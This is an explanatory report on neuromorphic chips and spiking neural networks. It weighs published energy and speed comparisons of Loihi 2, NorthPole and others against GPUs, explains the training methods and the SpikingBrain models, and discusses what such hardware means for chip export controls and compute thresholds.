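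Training can become more efficient without a new kind of machine. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They report that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times in six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is slower than the usual estimates, perhaps because their runs were about a million times smaller than a frontier run and missed methods that help only at scale. Still, a laboratory can use better text on whatever chips it has, which makes a change of hardware less urgent.

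### A middle view

Some people expect the new hardware to succeed without displacing advanced chips from the frontier. Patel and Singh come close to this view. They do not expect anything to replace the GPU, and they judge neuromorphic and photonic chips "not yet production-ready at frontier scale". But they see the market "fragmenting into specialized niches", with different hardware for different jobs. Olin-Ammentorp's comparison with the brain suggests that neuromorphic chips would suit edge devices.

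The history of processors partly supports this case. Intel's x86 design dominated personal computers for decades, while the simpler processors designed by the British company Arm took over mobile phones, where battery life mattered more. But Arm's designs later spread to laptops and data centres, so a technology can improve in a niche until it is good enough for the main market.

The middle view also holds that new hardware will complicate how governments measure AI. This part has fewer obvious supporters, and follows mainly from concessions by people discussing other subjects. One is the point Sastry and colleagues make about specialised military AI. Another is McCandlish's argument that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some highly capable models; Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. Both concerns are about efficient software on ordinary chips. Hardware whose work is not measured in FLOP would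 worsen the problem, even if it never trained a frontier model.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Can the new hardware run large models? Harithas's hopes for neuromorphic computing need the answer to be yes, at a cost that competes with a busy data centre. Holders of the middle view would be satisfied if it ran small models well on small devices.
2. Can it train them? If it can only run finished models, China will still need advanced chips, or somebody else's models, to have anything to run. Heim's side expects training to stay on advanced chips.
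3. Does it avoid the chip supply chain? A superb neuromorphic chip that needed TSMC's factories would leave the controls largely intact. One that older Chinese factories could make in quantity would be a real way round them, provided that it could also do the work.
4. Can the rules reach it? Heim expects regulators to reassess the controls as the technology changes. On the middle view, this could become a problem well before any new chip threatens the frontier, because the present rules judge chips by their performance on conventional arithmetic.

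## Running AI models on neuromorphic chips

Researchers have already run language models on neuromorphic chips, and some have reported large advantages over rival chips. IBM, for instance, reported 72.7 times the energy efficiency of an H100. Each such figure compares one model, run in one way, with one rival chip, and the advantage varies enormously with those choices.

### How a spiking neuron works

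Unlike a unit in most conventional networks, a spiking neuron keeps a running total of its inputs. Engineers call this total the membrane potential, after the voltage across a nerve cell's outer membrane. It grows as spikes arrive and leaks away over time. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets.

This is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, write each time step as three equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

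U[t] = H[t−1] + w₁x₁[t] + … + wₙxₙ[t]

S[t] = 1 if U[t] ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

H[t] = βU[t] if S[t] = 0, and V if S[t] = 1

U is the potential after new inputs arrive, and H is what the neuron carries over to the next step. S records whether the neuron fires, which happens when U reaches the threshold θ. The leak β is a number below 1, and V is the value to which the neuron resets, usually zero. Each x is 1 if the sending neuron has just fired and 0 if it has not, so the neuron only has to add up the weights of the inputs that fired. Addition takes less energy than multiplication. The leak still needs one multiplication per neuron, but that is far fewer than one for each of the thousands of connections a neuron may have.

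One example is a neuron with a threshold of 1, a leak of 0.9, a reset value of zero and one input with a weight of 0.6. At step 1 the input fires and the potential rises to 0.6. This is below the threshold, so the neuron does not fire, and it carries over 0.54. No spike arrives at step 2, and the potential leaks to 0.486. At step 3 the input fires again, which raises the potential to 1.086, and the neuron fires and resets to zero. If the second spike had arrived at step 5 instead, the old potential would have leaked to 0.39 and the new total would have been 0.99, just below the threshold. Two input spikes therefore make the neuron fire only if they come close together.

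### Where the energy saving comes from

Suppose a layer connects 1,000 sending neurons to 1,000 receiving ones, which takes a million weights. A GPU normally does a million multiplications and additions for each new input, whatever the input contains. For each neuron that fires a spike, a neuromorphic chip looks up that neuron's 1,000 outgoing weights and adds each one to the potential of the receiving neuron (Yousefzadeh, 2025, *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*). If 50 neurons fire, the chip does 50,000 additions. If none fire, it does almost no work. In the brain, usually only 1 to 10 per cent of neurons are active at once.

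The chip also keeps those weights beside the circuits that use them, which avoids much of the memory wall problem. According to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says fetching data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much energy as arithmetic in the company's four-bit format. Most of the possible energy saving therefore comes from not moving data, which does not require spikes.

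A rough formula for the energy a neuromorphic chip uses on a task is

E ≈ P × t + s × c × e

where P is the power the chip draws when idle, t is the time the task takes, s is the number of spikes, c is the number of connections each neuron has, and e is the energy for one update, including reading the weight. If the idle power is small, energy rises in proportion to the number of spikes.

The energy saving shrinks as activity rises, partly because a spike carries so little information. A conventional unit can send a number such as 11 in one step, whereas a spiking neuron may need many. If the layer described above takes four time steps for each input and 5 per cent of its neurons fire at each step, the chip does 200,000 additions. At 25 per cent it does a million, as many operations as the GPU, though each still uses less energy. At 50 per cent it does two million.

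Each spike also has to travel through the chip as a packet of data that identifies the neuron it came from, and telling 1,000 neurons apart takes 10 bits. Once more than about 100 of them fire, sending a one or a zero for every neuron would take fewer bits. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, conclude that communication overhead rises with spike rates and reduces the advantage of neuromorphic chips. Yousefzadeh's team found that communication mattered little in its own chip, SENECA, because each spike sets off so many updates that processing them takes most of the time and energy. That processing also increases with the number of spikes.

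Ordinary processors can also take advantage of inactive neurons. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) describes an addition to general-purpose processor cores that speeds up work on data with many zeros. Its developers compared it with several neuromorphic processors on one layer of a spiking network and judged it "highly effective". Yousefzadeh cites several cases in which off-the-shelf processors and GPUs outperformed specialised chips because good software could make better use of their flexible designs.

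### The main chips

IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million spiking neurons and used about 70 milliwatts, but it was rigid. Each neuron could send its spikes to only one other core, or processing unit, and Yousefzadeh notes that each neuron needed 26 bits of memory to record which one.

Intel released its first Loihi chip in 2018 and Loihi 2 in 2021. Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory and up to 8,192 neurons. Users can program how the neurons behave, and a spike can carry a whole number instead of just a one. These features let the chip run networks that are not strictly spiking. Loihi 2 is still a research processor, which Intel shares with universities, companies and government laboratories.

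Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, appeared in April 2024. It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven, with 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Intel claimed it could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second on conventional neural networks, at more than 15 trillion per second per watt, about ten times the efficiency of Nvidia's A100 (1.5 trillion). But Intel also gives the system's capacity as a little over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second, about a fiftieth of 20 quadrillion. The larger number probably includes operations that the system skips because they involve zeros. Darwin Monkey, a newer Chinese system, has more neurons than Hala Point.

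SpiNNaker2, which grew out of a chip developed for Europe's Human Brain Project, consists of many small, general-purpose Arm processors with added circuits for common neural-network operations. In Yousefzadeh's comparison of chips running the same small, fully connected network, SpiNNaker2 took 1 millisecond and 7.1 microjoules per input, while the first Loihi took 3.4 milliseconds and 372 microjoules. Both chips are neuromorphic, yet Loihi used 52 times as much energy, so knowing that a chip is neuromorphic is little help in judging its efficiency.

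NorthPole, which IBM introduced in 2023, is TrueNorth's successor but does not use spikes. It performs ordinary low-precision arithmetic on 256 cores, with 192 megabytes of memory spread among them. It meets only half of the usual definition of a neuromorphic chip: it keeps memory beside the processing units but does not wait for signals to arrive. According to NAND Research (2023), NorthPole was 25 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, on tests such as image recognition, and five times as efficient as the H100.

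Much of the news in 2026 concerned plans. *The Brain-Like Revolution* (TokenRing, 2026), a syndicated article, described a Loihi 3 that Intel had supposedly released in January, with eight times as many neurons as Loihi 2. The claim is doubtful, because Intel's own overview, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, still listed Loihi 2 as its newest neuromorphic chip in July. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reported that in December Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one.

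Naveen Rao, who had already sold an AI chip company to Intel, co-founded Unconventional AI in September 2025. Three months later it raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to 최 (2026), in *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’* ("Breaking the rules of 80 years of computing"). The company wants to use the physical behaviour of circuits to do the work of a neural network directly, instead of simulating the network with numbers, and to cut energy use by a factor of 1,000. It has yet to prove that reduction with a chip.

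### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of a language model on a spiking chip, in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They started with a 370-million-parameter model that avoids matrix multiplication. Nearly all of its weights are −c, 0 or +c, where c is a scaling factor shared by the whole matrix. To compute a weighted sum, the chip adds the inputs with weight +c, subtracts those with weight −c, skips those with weight 0 and multiplies the result by c once. About 35 per cent of the weights are zero.

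The model also replaces the transformer's comparison of every token with all the earlier ones. It uses a recurrent unit instead, whose main step is

hₜ = fₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)cₜ

Here h is the unit's internal state and cₜ (a different quantity from the scaling factor) is new information from the current token. The model also uses the token to compute fₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state is kept. The unit works much like the leaky neuron, except that its leak changes with the input. This design suits Loihi 2, which stores each neuron's state beside the circuits that update it. The model needs no key-value cache, so the computation for each new token does not grow with the length of the text.

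Loihi 2 cannot do floating-point arithmetic, so Abreu and colleagues rounded the model's numbers to integers, mostly 16-bit ones for the values that pass between neurons. Rounding did not lower the average score on six multiple-choice tests, which was 39.8 per cent, against 39.6 per cent for the original. They then put each of the model's 24 blocks on a separate chip and measured the chips both reading a prompt, when the whole text is available and they can work on many tokens at once, and generating a reply, one token at a time.

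For comparison they used the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for edge devices that draws at most 15 watts, and an H100. All the machines served one request at a time. The generation figures in the table are for sequences of 500 tokens.

| Model and hardware | Tokens generated per second | Millijoules per token generated | Millijoules per token read, 500-token text | Millijoules per token read, 16,000-token text |
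|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370M model without matrix multiplication, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| The same model, one H100 | 13.4 | 10,100 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| 370M transformer, one H100 | 22.4 | 5,500 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| 400M Llama-style transformer, Jetson | 14.3 | 723 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2-500M transformer, Jetson | 13.4 | 791 | 17.9 | 5.3 |

Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as the Jetson, with roughly half the energy per token. It used one twenty-fifth of the energy of the H100 running the same model. Abreu and colleagues call the Loihi figures estimates from a preliminary build. They measured the power of the 24 chips directly but left out the layers that turn words into numbers and numbers back into words. Including those layers would bring the total to about 31 chips.

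The build also shows how much performance can be lost in scaling from one chip to many. From a test of a single block on a single chip, Abreu and colleagues had projected 71.3 tokens per second and 59 millijoules per token for the whole model. The 24-chip system managed 41.5 tokens per second and used nearly seven times the projected energy per token. During text generation, each token has to pass through all the blocks before the next can start, so only one chip is busy at any moment. The others still draw power, the P in the formula above, although introductions to the subject, such as TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?*, often describe the energy use of idle neurons as negligible. The chips together drew about 17 watts while generating text, compared with about 10 for the Jetson, so Loihi 2 used less energy per token than the Jetson only because it finished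 sooner. Abreu and colleagues expect further work to bring the energy down towards their projection.

The H100 comparison is much weaker than it looks, partly because an H100 is not normally used to serve a model this small to one person. The transformer's 370 million parameters take up 0.74 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which the H100 can read from memory in about 0.2 milliseconds, yet it took 45 milliseconds per token. The GPU must have been idle for nearly all of that time, probably because its software took longer to launch each small step than the GPU took to carry it out, but it still drew more than 120 watts.

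The result reverses for reading long prompts, which gives the H100 more work to do in parallel. Running the same model, the H100 read a 16,000-token text about 13 times as fast as the Loihi system and used a quarter of the energy per token.

Lower precision on the Jetson might also remove much of Loihi's twofold energy advantage. The Jetson's models used 16-bit numbers, and versions with four-bit parameters would have a quarter as much parameter data to fetch. The Jetson was also running better models. Qwen2-500M scored 51.1 per cent on the six tests, over 11 points above the model on Loihi 2. On Winogrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, the Loihi model scored 50.1 per cent, no better than guessing. The new architecture probably accounts for little of the gap, since a transformer of the same size from the same earlier project scored 41.1 per cent. Abreu and colleagues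 expect that better training would improve both the Loihi model and the transformer.

### When a GPU catches up

An earlier Loihi 2 experiment used much smaller networks but ran them in more than one way. In *A Diagonal Structured State Space Model on Loihi 2*, Meyer, Weidel and colleagues (2024) tested a state-space model, a type of recurrent network, on recognising images fed to it one pixel at a time. A handwritten digit becomes a sequence of 784 pixels. The networks had 67,000 parameters for digits and 265,000 for small colour photographs.

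A state-space model is useful for this comparison because the same network has two mathematically equivalent forms. The recurrent form updates an internal state after each pixel. The convolutional form processes the whole sequence in one operation, which suits a GPU but requires all the pixels in advance.

When a result was needed after every pixel, Loihi 2 used 1,000 times less energy on the photographs than a Jetson running the recurrent form, and it responded 75 times as fast. When complete images were available and the Jetson could process 256 digits together, the Jetson used 0.217 millijoules per digit against 1.83 for Loihi 2, and it classified 28,853 digits per second against 106. The Jetson's energy use ranged from 12.3 joules per digit in the recurrent form to 0.217 millijoules in batches of 256, a factor of nearly 57,000 for the same chip and an equivalent network. The result of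 a comparison with Loihi 2 therefore depends largely on how the experimenter chooses to run the Jetson.

These results also allow a rough estimate of the batch size at which the Jetson uses as little energy per request as Loihi 2. Olin-Ammentorp's formula for batching puts the energy per request at m + k/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch. The Jetson used 23 millijoules for a single digit and 0.217 per digit in a batch of 256, which gives k ≈ 22.9 and m ≈ 0.13. With those values, the Jetson matches Loihi 2's 1.83 millijoules at a batch of about 14. For the photographs, which used the larger network, it does so at a batch of three. Each estimate relies on just two measurements, but they suggest that a modest number of simultaneous requests can be enough to favour a GPU.

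The Jetson was at a disadvantage because Meyer and colleagues could not use Nvidia's best optimisation software for it and ran it with 32-bit numbers. They do not expect better software to change the overall pattern. Rounding to integers reduced the Loihi version's accuracy on the photographs, to 84.1 per cent against 86.5. But a sensor that has to react to each new reading cannot wait for a batch, so Loihi 2 does have an advantage in that job.

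### NorthPole against the H100

IBM's NorthPole experiments come closer to the work data centres do. In 2024 an IBM team ran a language model with 3 billion parameters, a smaller relative of the company's Granite code model, on 16 NorthPole cards in one server. The server produced 28,356 tokens per second for 28 users, and each user received a new token every millisecond or just under. The 16 cards together drew 672 watts, about as much as one H100.

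*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Modha, 2024) reports two headline results. NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an H100 in a comparison of systems set up to respond quickly, and it responded 46.9 times as fast as a different, 5-nanometre GPU in a comparison of systems set up to save energy. Because the GPUs differ, readers cannot combine the two figures into a claim about any one rival.

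Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, describe the test conditions behind NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage over the H100 in tokens per second per watt. The H100 served one user and produced 406 tokens per second at 700 watts, or 0.58 tokens per second per watt. NorthPole served 28 users and produced 42.2 tokens per second per watt. Both systems stored the parameters in four bits, but the GPU used 16-bit numbers for the values passing between layers, while NorthPole used four-bit numbers and so had less data to move and simpler arithmetic to do.

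If the H100 had served 28 users with no loss of speed to any of them, the gap would have shrunk from 72.7 times to 2.6 times. This is the best case for the GPU, because in practice each user's text would arrive more slowly as the batch grew. Better GPU software would not fully remove NorthPole's advantage, because its cards form a pipeline in which different users' tokens pass through different layers at once, keeping the hardware busy while each user still gets fast replies. A person reading a chatbot's answer does not need a thousand tokens per second, but an AI agent that works through thousands of steps might benefit a great deal.

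A buyer would also have to weigh the saving in electricity against the cost of the chips. IBM used 16 NorthPole chips of about 800 square millimetres each, about 16 times as much silicon as one H100, although NorthPole uses an older and cheaper manufacturing process.

Kashif and colleagues treat NorthPole as an event-driven chip and estimate that it needs about a hundredth as many operations as the H100. This seems mistaken, because NorthPole doesn't use spikes, and a model with 3 billion parameters takes about 6 billion operations per token on either chip. The savings come from fetching parameters from nearby memory and using numbers with fewer bits.

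A later system ran IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 model. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) reports a delay of 2.8 milliseconds between tokens, or about 357 tokens per second for each user. With 2,000 tokens of text per user, the system served 28 people at once and produced 10,341 tokens per second in total. With 4,000 tokens each, it served 14 and produced 5,098. It handled about 57,000 tokens of text in both cases, so doubling the length of each conversation halved the number of users. The key-value cache limits NorthPole as it limits GPUs, and NorthPole has much less memory to store it in.

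Conventional hardware has also improved since the H100. In August 2026 Nvidia began full production of a 256-chip rack designed for fast replies. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*, the rack reached 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of text. Nvidia measured this on a private test service, and the models and power use differ, so the result isn't directly comparable with NorthPole's. But the rack is a more relevant comparison than an H100 serving one person, and it handles far longer texts than the NorthPole system did.

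### A large language model made of spikes

In the Loihi and NorthPole experiments with language models, the units passed one another numbers of several bits, so neither experiment tested whether a large model can work with simple spikes. Xu, Qiu and their colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese institutions, addressed that question in 2026 with SDLLM (spike-driven large language model). They converted existing Llama and Qwen models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

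Xu and colleagues convert the model in two steps. First they round each value in the network to a whole number, which becomes a spike count. Then they spread that count over several time steps, so that a value of 3 becomes three spikes. The rounding is the harmful step, because an error in an important part of the signal can spoil the model's answer. During its original training, the model learned scaling factors that indicate which parts of the signal matter most. An earlier method merged these factors into the weights before rounding. Xu and colleagues keep them separate, so less of the error falls on the most important parts.

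A four-bit value can be any of 16 numbers, so plain spikes would need up to 15 time steps to convey it. Xu and colleagues halve the number of steps by also allowing negative spikes. They also set small potentials to zero, so that more neurons stay silent. In their illustration, the share of neurons firing at each step falls from 50 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent. Together the two changes cut the number of additions to between a tenth and a fifth of the original.

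This roughly agrees with their claim that SDLLM uses a seventh of the energy of the previous spiking language model, with 4.2 per cent higher accuracy. They also report that it uses as little as a thirteenth of the energy of a conventional four-bit model, at about the accuracy of the best four-bit methods. Researchers usually estimate such savings by counting a network's operations and assigning a standard amount of energy to each. These figures are best read as estimates of that kind, since Xu and colleagues offer the model as "inspiration" for the next generation of neuromorphic chips. A working chip would also use energy to carry spikes between cores, store potentials and idle, and the Loihi 2 experiment showed how far these overheads can move a result from its projection.

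SDLLM shows that converting a model of useful size to spikes no longer has to ruin its performance. Whether the converted model saves energy depends on having a chip that can hold it.

### Towards fair comparisons

Neuromorphic researchers have long measured their chips in incompatible units, such as synaptic operations per second, joules per inference or spikes per neuron, and each group has tended to choose tasks that suit its own design. Kashif and colleagues compare this to deep learning before ImageNet, the shared set of labelled photographs that let researchers rank image-recognition systems.

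A group of university and company laboratories proposed NeuroBench in 2023 to try to fix this. Kashif and colleagues describe its three layers. The task layer sets common problems, including image recognition, prediction over time, control, and recognizing gestures filmed with event cameras, which report only the pixels that change. The model layer accepts both spiking networks and conventional networks converted to spikes. The platform layer requires results from neuromorphic chips, GPUs and ordinary processors in the same form, with response time, power draw and energy per sample. Researchers share reference code so that others can repeat the measurements.

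A standard reporting format makes a poor baseline much harder to hide. If one team reports that its GPU processed one image at a time in 32-bit numbers, another team can rerun the test with a larger batch and shorter numbers. But NeuroBench cannot provide a single correct setting, because the right one depends on whether the chip will serve one person, as in a hearing aid, or many at once.

The tasks are also small. Kashif and colleagues cite 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to classify one handwritten digit, against 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs, an advantage of at least 4,000 times. Meyer and colleagues brought a Jetson down to 0.217 millijoules with a batch of 256, which would reduce that advantage to less than 90 times. Neither result shows how a chip would handle a language model, whose parameters and key-value cache do not fit in one chip's memory.

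Xu, Banerjee and Gupta argue that energy figures for language models should also specify batch size, sequence length, precision and the pattern of zeros, and should cover the power used by the whole system, not only the processor. They expect neuromorphic chips to keep their advantage most reliably in always-on sensors, where the incoming data are naturally sparse.

The inference results are consistent with them and support the middle view more than Harithas's. Loihi 2 can save a great deal of energy when running a small model that has to respond to each new signal. NorthPole comes closest to competing with GPUs in the data centre, but it uses ordinary arithmetic, and its tests reached only 8 billion parameters and a few thousand tokens per user. A convincing test would run a model of at least 70 billion parameters at the same precision on both the neuromorphic chip and the GPU, with each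 serving as many users as it could at an acceptable speed. None of the experiments here did that, so they provide little evidence that a busy data centre could rely less on GPUs.

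## Training AI models with spiking neurons

The language models that ran on Loihi 2 and NorthPole were first trained on conventional hardware. According to *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026), researchers commonly train a network elsewhere and then load its parameters onto the neuromorphic chip, because training on the chip is "substantially more difficult".

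### Why training is harder than running

When a chip runs a network, signals travel in one direction, and the chip can discard most layers' outputs as soon as the next layer has used them. Training adds the backward pass, which finds the gradient: how much the loss, or error in the network's output, would change if each weight changed slightly. The computer then adjusts every weight w:

new w = old w − η × gradient

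The learning rate η is a small number that keeps each step short. To find the gradient, the computer has to store every layer's outputs until the backward pass reaches them, and send errors back along connections that normally carry signals forwards. Each core of a neuromorphic chip has a small memory, which leaves little room for the stored outputs.

A further problem is that spikes leave the training algorithm without a usable gradient to determine whether to raise or lower a weight. The example neuron in the previous section had a threshold of 1, a leak of 0.9 and one input, which fired at steps 1 and 3. If the input has weight w, the potential at step 3 is 0.81w left over from the first spike plus w from the second, or 1.81w. With a weight of 0.6, the potential reaches 1.086 and the neuron fires once, at step 3. Any weight from about 0.553 to just under 1 gives the same output, so a slight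 change within that range has no effect and the gradient is zero. At the bottom of the range, the output jumps from no spike to one, and the gradient is undefined.

### Surrogate gradients

The most common remedy is to pretend, in the backward pass only, that the neuron responds smoothly. The forward pass keeps the all-or-nothing spike, as *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026) explains, and the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. *Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks for Sensing-Aided Beam Prediction* (2026) gives the slope of one popular curve, based on the arctangent function, as

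slope = α / (2 × [1 + (πα(U − θ)/2)²])

where U is the neuron's potential, θ is its threshold and α sets how sharply the curve rises. With α = 2 the slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.93 at the example neuron's potential of 1.086, and only 0.09 at a potential of zero. Neurons that nearly fired, or only just fired, therefore learn the most.

In the example, the potential rises by 1.81 for each unit of weight, so the estimated gradient is 0.93 × 1.81, or about 1.7. Suppose the neuron should have stayed silent, and the loss is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.03, the weight drops from 0.6 to about 0.55. The potential at step 3 is then 0.99, and the neuron no longer fires.

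This method takes a lot of memory. A neuron's potential depends on what happened earlier, so the computer has to treat each time step as another layer and work back through all of them, a process called backpropagation through time. A network that takes four time steps per input has to store about four times as many neuron states as it would for one. The gradient also tends to vanish or explode over long sequences, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning methods. With a leak of 0.9, an input from 100 steps ago counts for 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original strength.

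Surrogate gradients can produce accurate networks. The same survey reports that QKFormer, a spiking transformer, scored 85.65 per cent on ImageNet, which would be respectable for a conventional network. Language models are harder to train this way. Xu and colleagues, who built the spiking model SDLLM, say that the method typically requires a lot of computing resources, and that earlier spiking language models such as SpikingBERT had only millions of parameters. Newer ones have also relied on other techniques. *BiSpikCLM* (2026), for example, combines surrogate gradients with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

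### Converting a trained network

Conversion, which Xu and colleagues used for SDLLM, avoids the gradient problem by turning an ordinary trained network into a spiking one. Training takes no more memory than it does for an ordinary network, but the converted network can take many time steps to run. According to *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the report on the first of two spiking models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sending a count of 256 as plain spikes takes 256 steps. Negative spikes, which SDLLM also uses, halve the number of steps. Letting each step stand for one binary digit, so that later spikes count for more, cuts it to eight.

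The other drawback is that rounding reduces accuracy. Developers often recover some of it with a little further training. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) converted a translation model with about 250 million parameters to spikes over eight time steps, then fine-tuned it for 1,000 training steps, all on an Nvidia GPU.

For export controls, the main drawback of conversion is that somebody has to train the original network first. Conversion could reduce a country's need for advanced chips to run models, but not to train them.

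### Learning without a backward pass

Local learning rules change each connection using only information available near it. They are designed to avoid storing a record of everything the neurons did and replaying it backwards, which brains don't appear to do either.

The best-known learning rule for spiking neurons is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, it probably helped to cause the spike, and the connection becomes stronger. If it fires shortly afterwards, the connection becomes weaker. A common version multiplies the largest possible change by e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the time between the two spikes and τ is often about 20 milliseconds. With τ at 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61 per cent of the largest change, and a gap of 40 milliseconds produces 14 per cent.

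STDP needs very little memory, because each connection only has to store when its two neurons last fired. But the rule doesn't take into account whether the network gave the right answer. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* lists difficulty scaling to deep networks as STDP's main weakness.

A method called e-prop adds that missing information. Wolfgang Maass and colleagues described it in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (2020). Each connection keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of how much it has recently contributed to the receiving neuron's firing. The chip also sends each neuron a learning signal based on the network's current error. The change in a weight is then

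−η × (L[1]e[1] + L[2]e[2] + … + L[T]e[T])

where L[t] is the learning signal and e[t] the trace at time step t. In the example neuron, the trace at step 3 is the decayed sum of its input spikes, 1.81, multiplied by the surrogate slope of 0.93. This is the same 1.7 as before, but the chip has worked it out as it went along, without storing the earlier steps. The approximation begins when neurons are connected in loops, since e-prop ignores the effect that a spike has later on through other neurons.

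Maass and colleagues reported that e-prop approaches the accuracy of backpropagation through time. Its memory use does not grow with the length of the sequence, but it isn't always lower than that of backpropagation through time. A layer with 1,000 sending and 1,000 receiving neurons has a million connections, so e-prop needs up to a million traces. Backpropagation through time stores a million potentials for the receiving neurons only after 1,000 time steps. E-prop therefore saves memory on long sequences, or on a chip that has to learn continuously.

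A compromise is to cut the network into blocks and give each block its own error to learn from. *Toward On-Chip Training of Spiking Neural Networks for Dense Event-Based Vision* (2026) reports that this reduced peak training memory by 39.6 per cent and improved accuracy at estimating motion from an event camera, though not at labelling the parts of a scene. But the researchers ran the tests on GPUs with 32-bit numbers and prepared the blocks' targets in advance, whereas a chip in use would have to prepare them itself.

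None of these local rules has yet matched ordinary training on large models. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes from its review of recurrent networks that whether a network scales depends more on the learning method than on the type of neuron. The largest spiking language models have therefore come from conversion.

### SpikingBrain

In September 2025 the team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released two SpikingBrain models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Pan and colleagues changed how it handles earlier text. In the smaller model, half the layers compare each token only with the most recent 4,000, and the other half compress everything earlier into a running summary of fixed size. The model therefore doesn't need a key-value cache that keeps growing.

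The larger model has 16 copies of most of the network's feed-forward blocks, the parts between the attention steps, and a router that picks one copy of each block for each token. One further copy of each of these blocks is always active. The copies became different from one another during training. Only about 12 billion of the 76 billion parameters are used for any one token.

The team then trained the models on about 150 billion more tokens, under 2 per cent of the data typically needed to train from scratch. Training ran for more than two weeks without interruption on hundreds of C550 GPUs made by the Chinese company MetaX. For the smaller model, the MetaX chips achieved 23.4 per cent of their theoretical speed, close to the 25.8 per cent that Nvidia's A800 reached in the same set-up. These results are useful evidence about Chinese GPUs but not about neuromorphic chips.

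Spikes came in at the end. The long training run used ordinary floating-point numbers, and the team converted the finished models afterwards. It set each group of neurons' threshold from the average size of its inputs:

threshold = average size of the inputs / k

number of spikes = input / threshold, rounded

The value k controls how often the neurons fire. If the inputs average 0.8 in size and k is 4, the threshold is 0.2, and an input of 0.65 becomes three spikes. Calibration for the smaller model took about 1.5 hours on one GPU. The method can also work during training, where the backward pass ignores the rounding.

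The 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 74.2 for the Qwen model it came from. The 76-billion-parameter model had ten times as many parameters as the Qwen model but scored 73.6, slightly below Qwen's 75.3 in that comparison. These scores are for the versions without spikes. Adding spikes and storing the weights in eight bits lowered the average score on a set of tests by about another 2 per cent.

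Pan and colleagues also estimated that spikes would cut the energy for arithmetic by 97.7 per cent. A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An 8-bit addition takes 0.03, and each input produces 1.13 spikes on average, so the additions take 0.034 picojoules per input. The estimate leaves out the energy for fetching the weights, which often exceeds the energy for arithmetic. A chip can skip fetching weights only for inputs that produce no spikes, which made up 18.4 per cent, so a chip that kept its weights in external memory would still have to fetch more than four-fifths of them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate assumes idealised hardware.

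### The second version

SpikingBrain 2, with 5 billion parameters, followed in April 2026. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (*SpikingBrain2.0*, 2026) started from Qwen3-4B, a newer Alibaba model, and trained on Nvidia A100s instead of Chinese chips. The language model took 4,656 GPU-hours and a second version that also handles images took 1,977, for a total of 6,633.

Most of the improvement came from a better conversion method. The new model learned to reproduce both the original Qwen model's predictions and the outputs of its attention layers. After 3 billion tokens of this training, its MMLU score was 96.4 per cent of Qwen's. The team then trained it on longer documents, for a total of 14 billion tokens, about a tenth of what the first version needed. Finally, they trained it on instructions and worked reasoning.

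On average the model recovered more than 95 per cent of Qwen3-4B's performance on general tests, but the average hides some large gaps.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight general tests, before instruction training | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| MMLU, after instruction training | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.0 | 68.8 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 72.3 | 52.3 |
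| 2024 AIME mathematics competition, reasoning versions | 76.7 | 33.3 |

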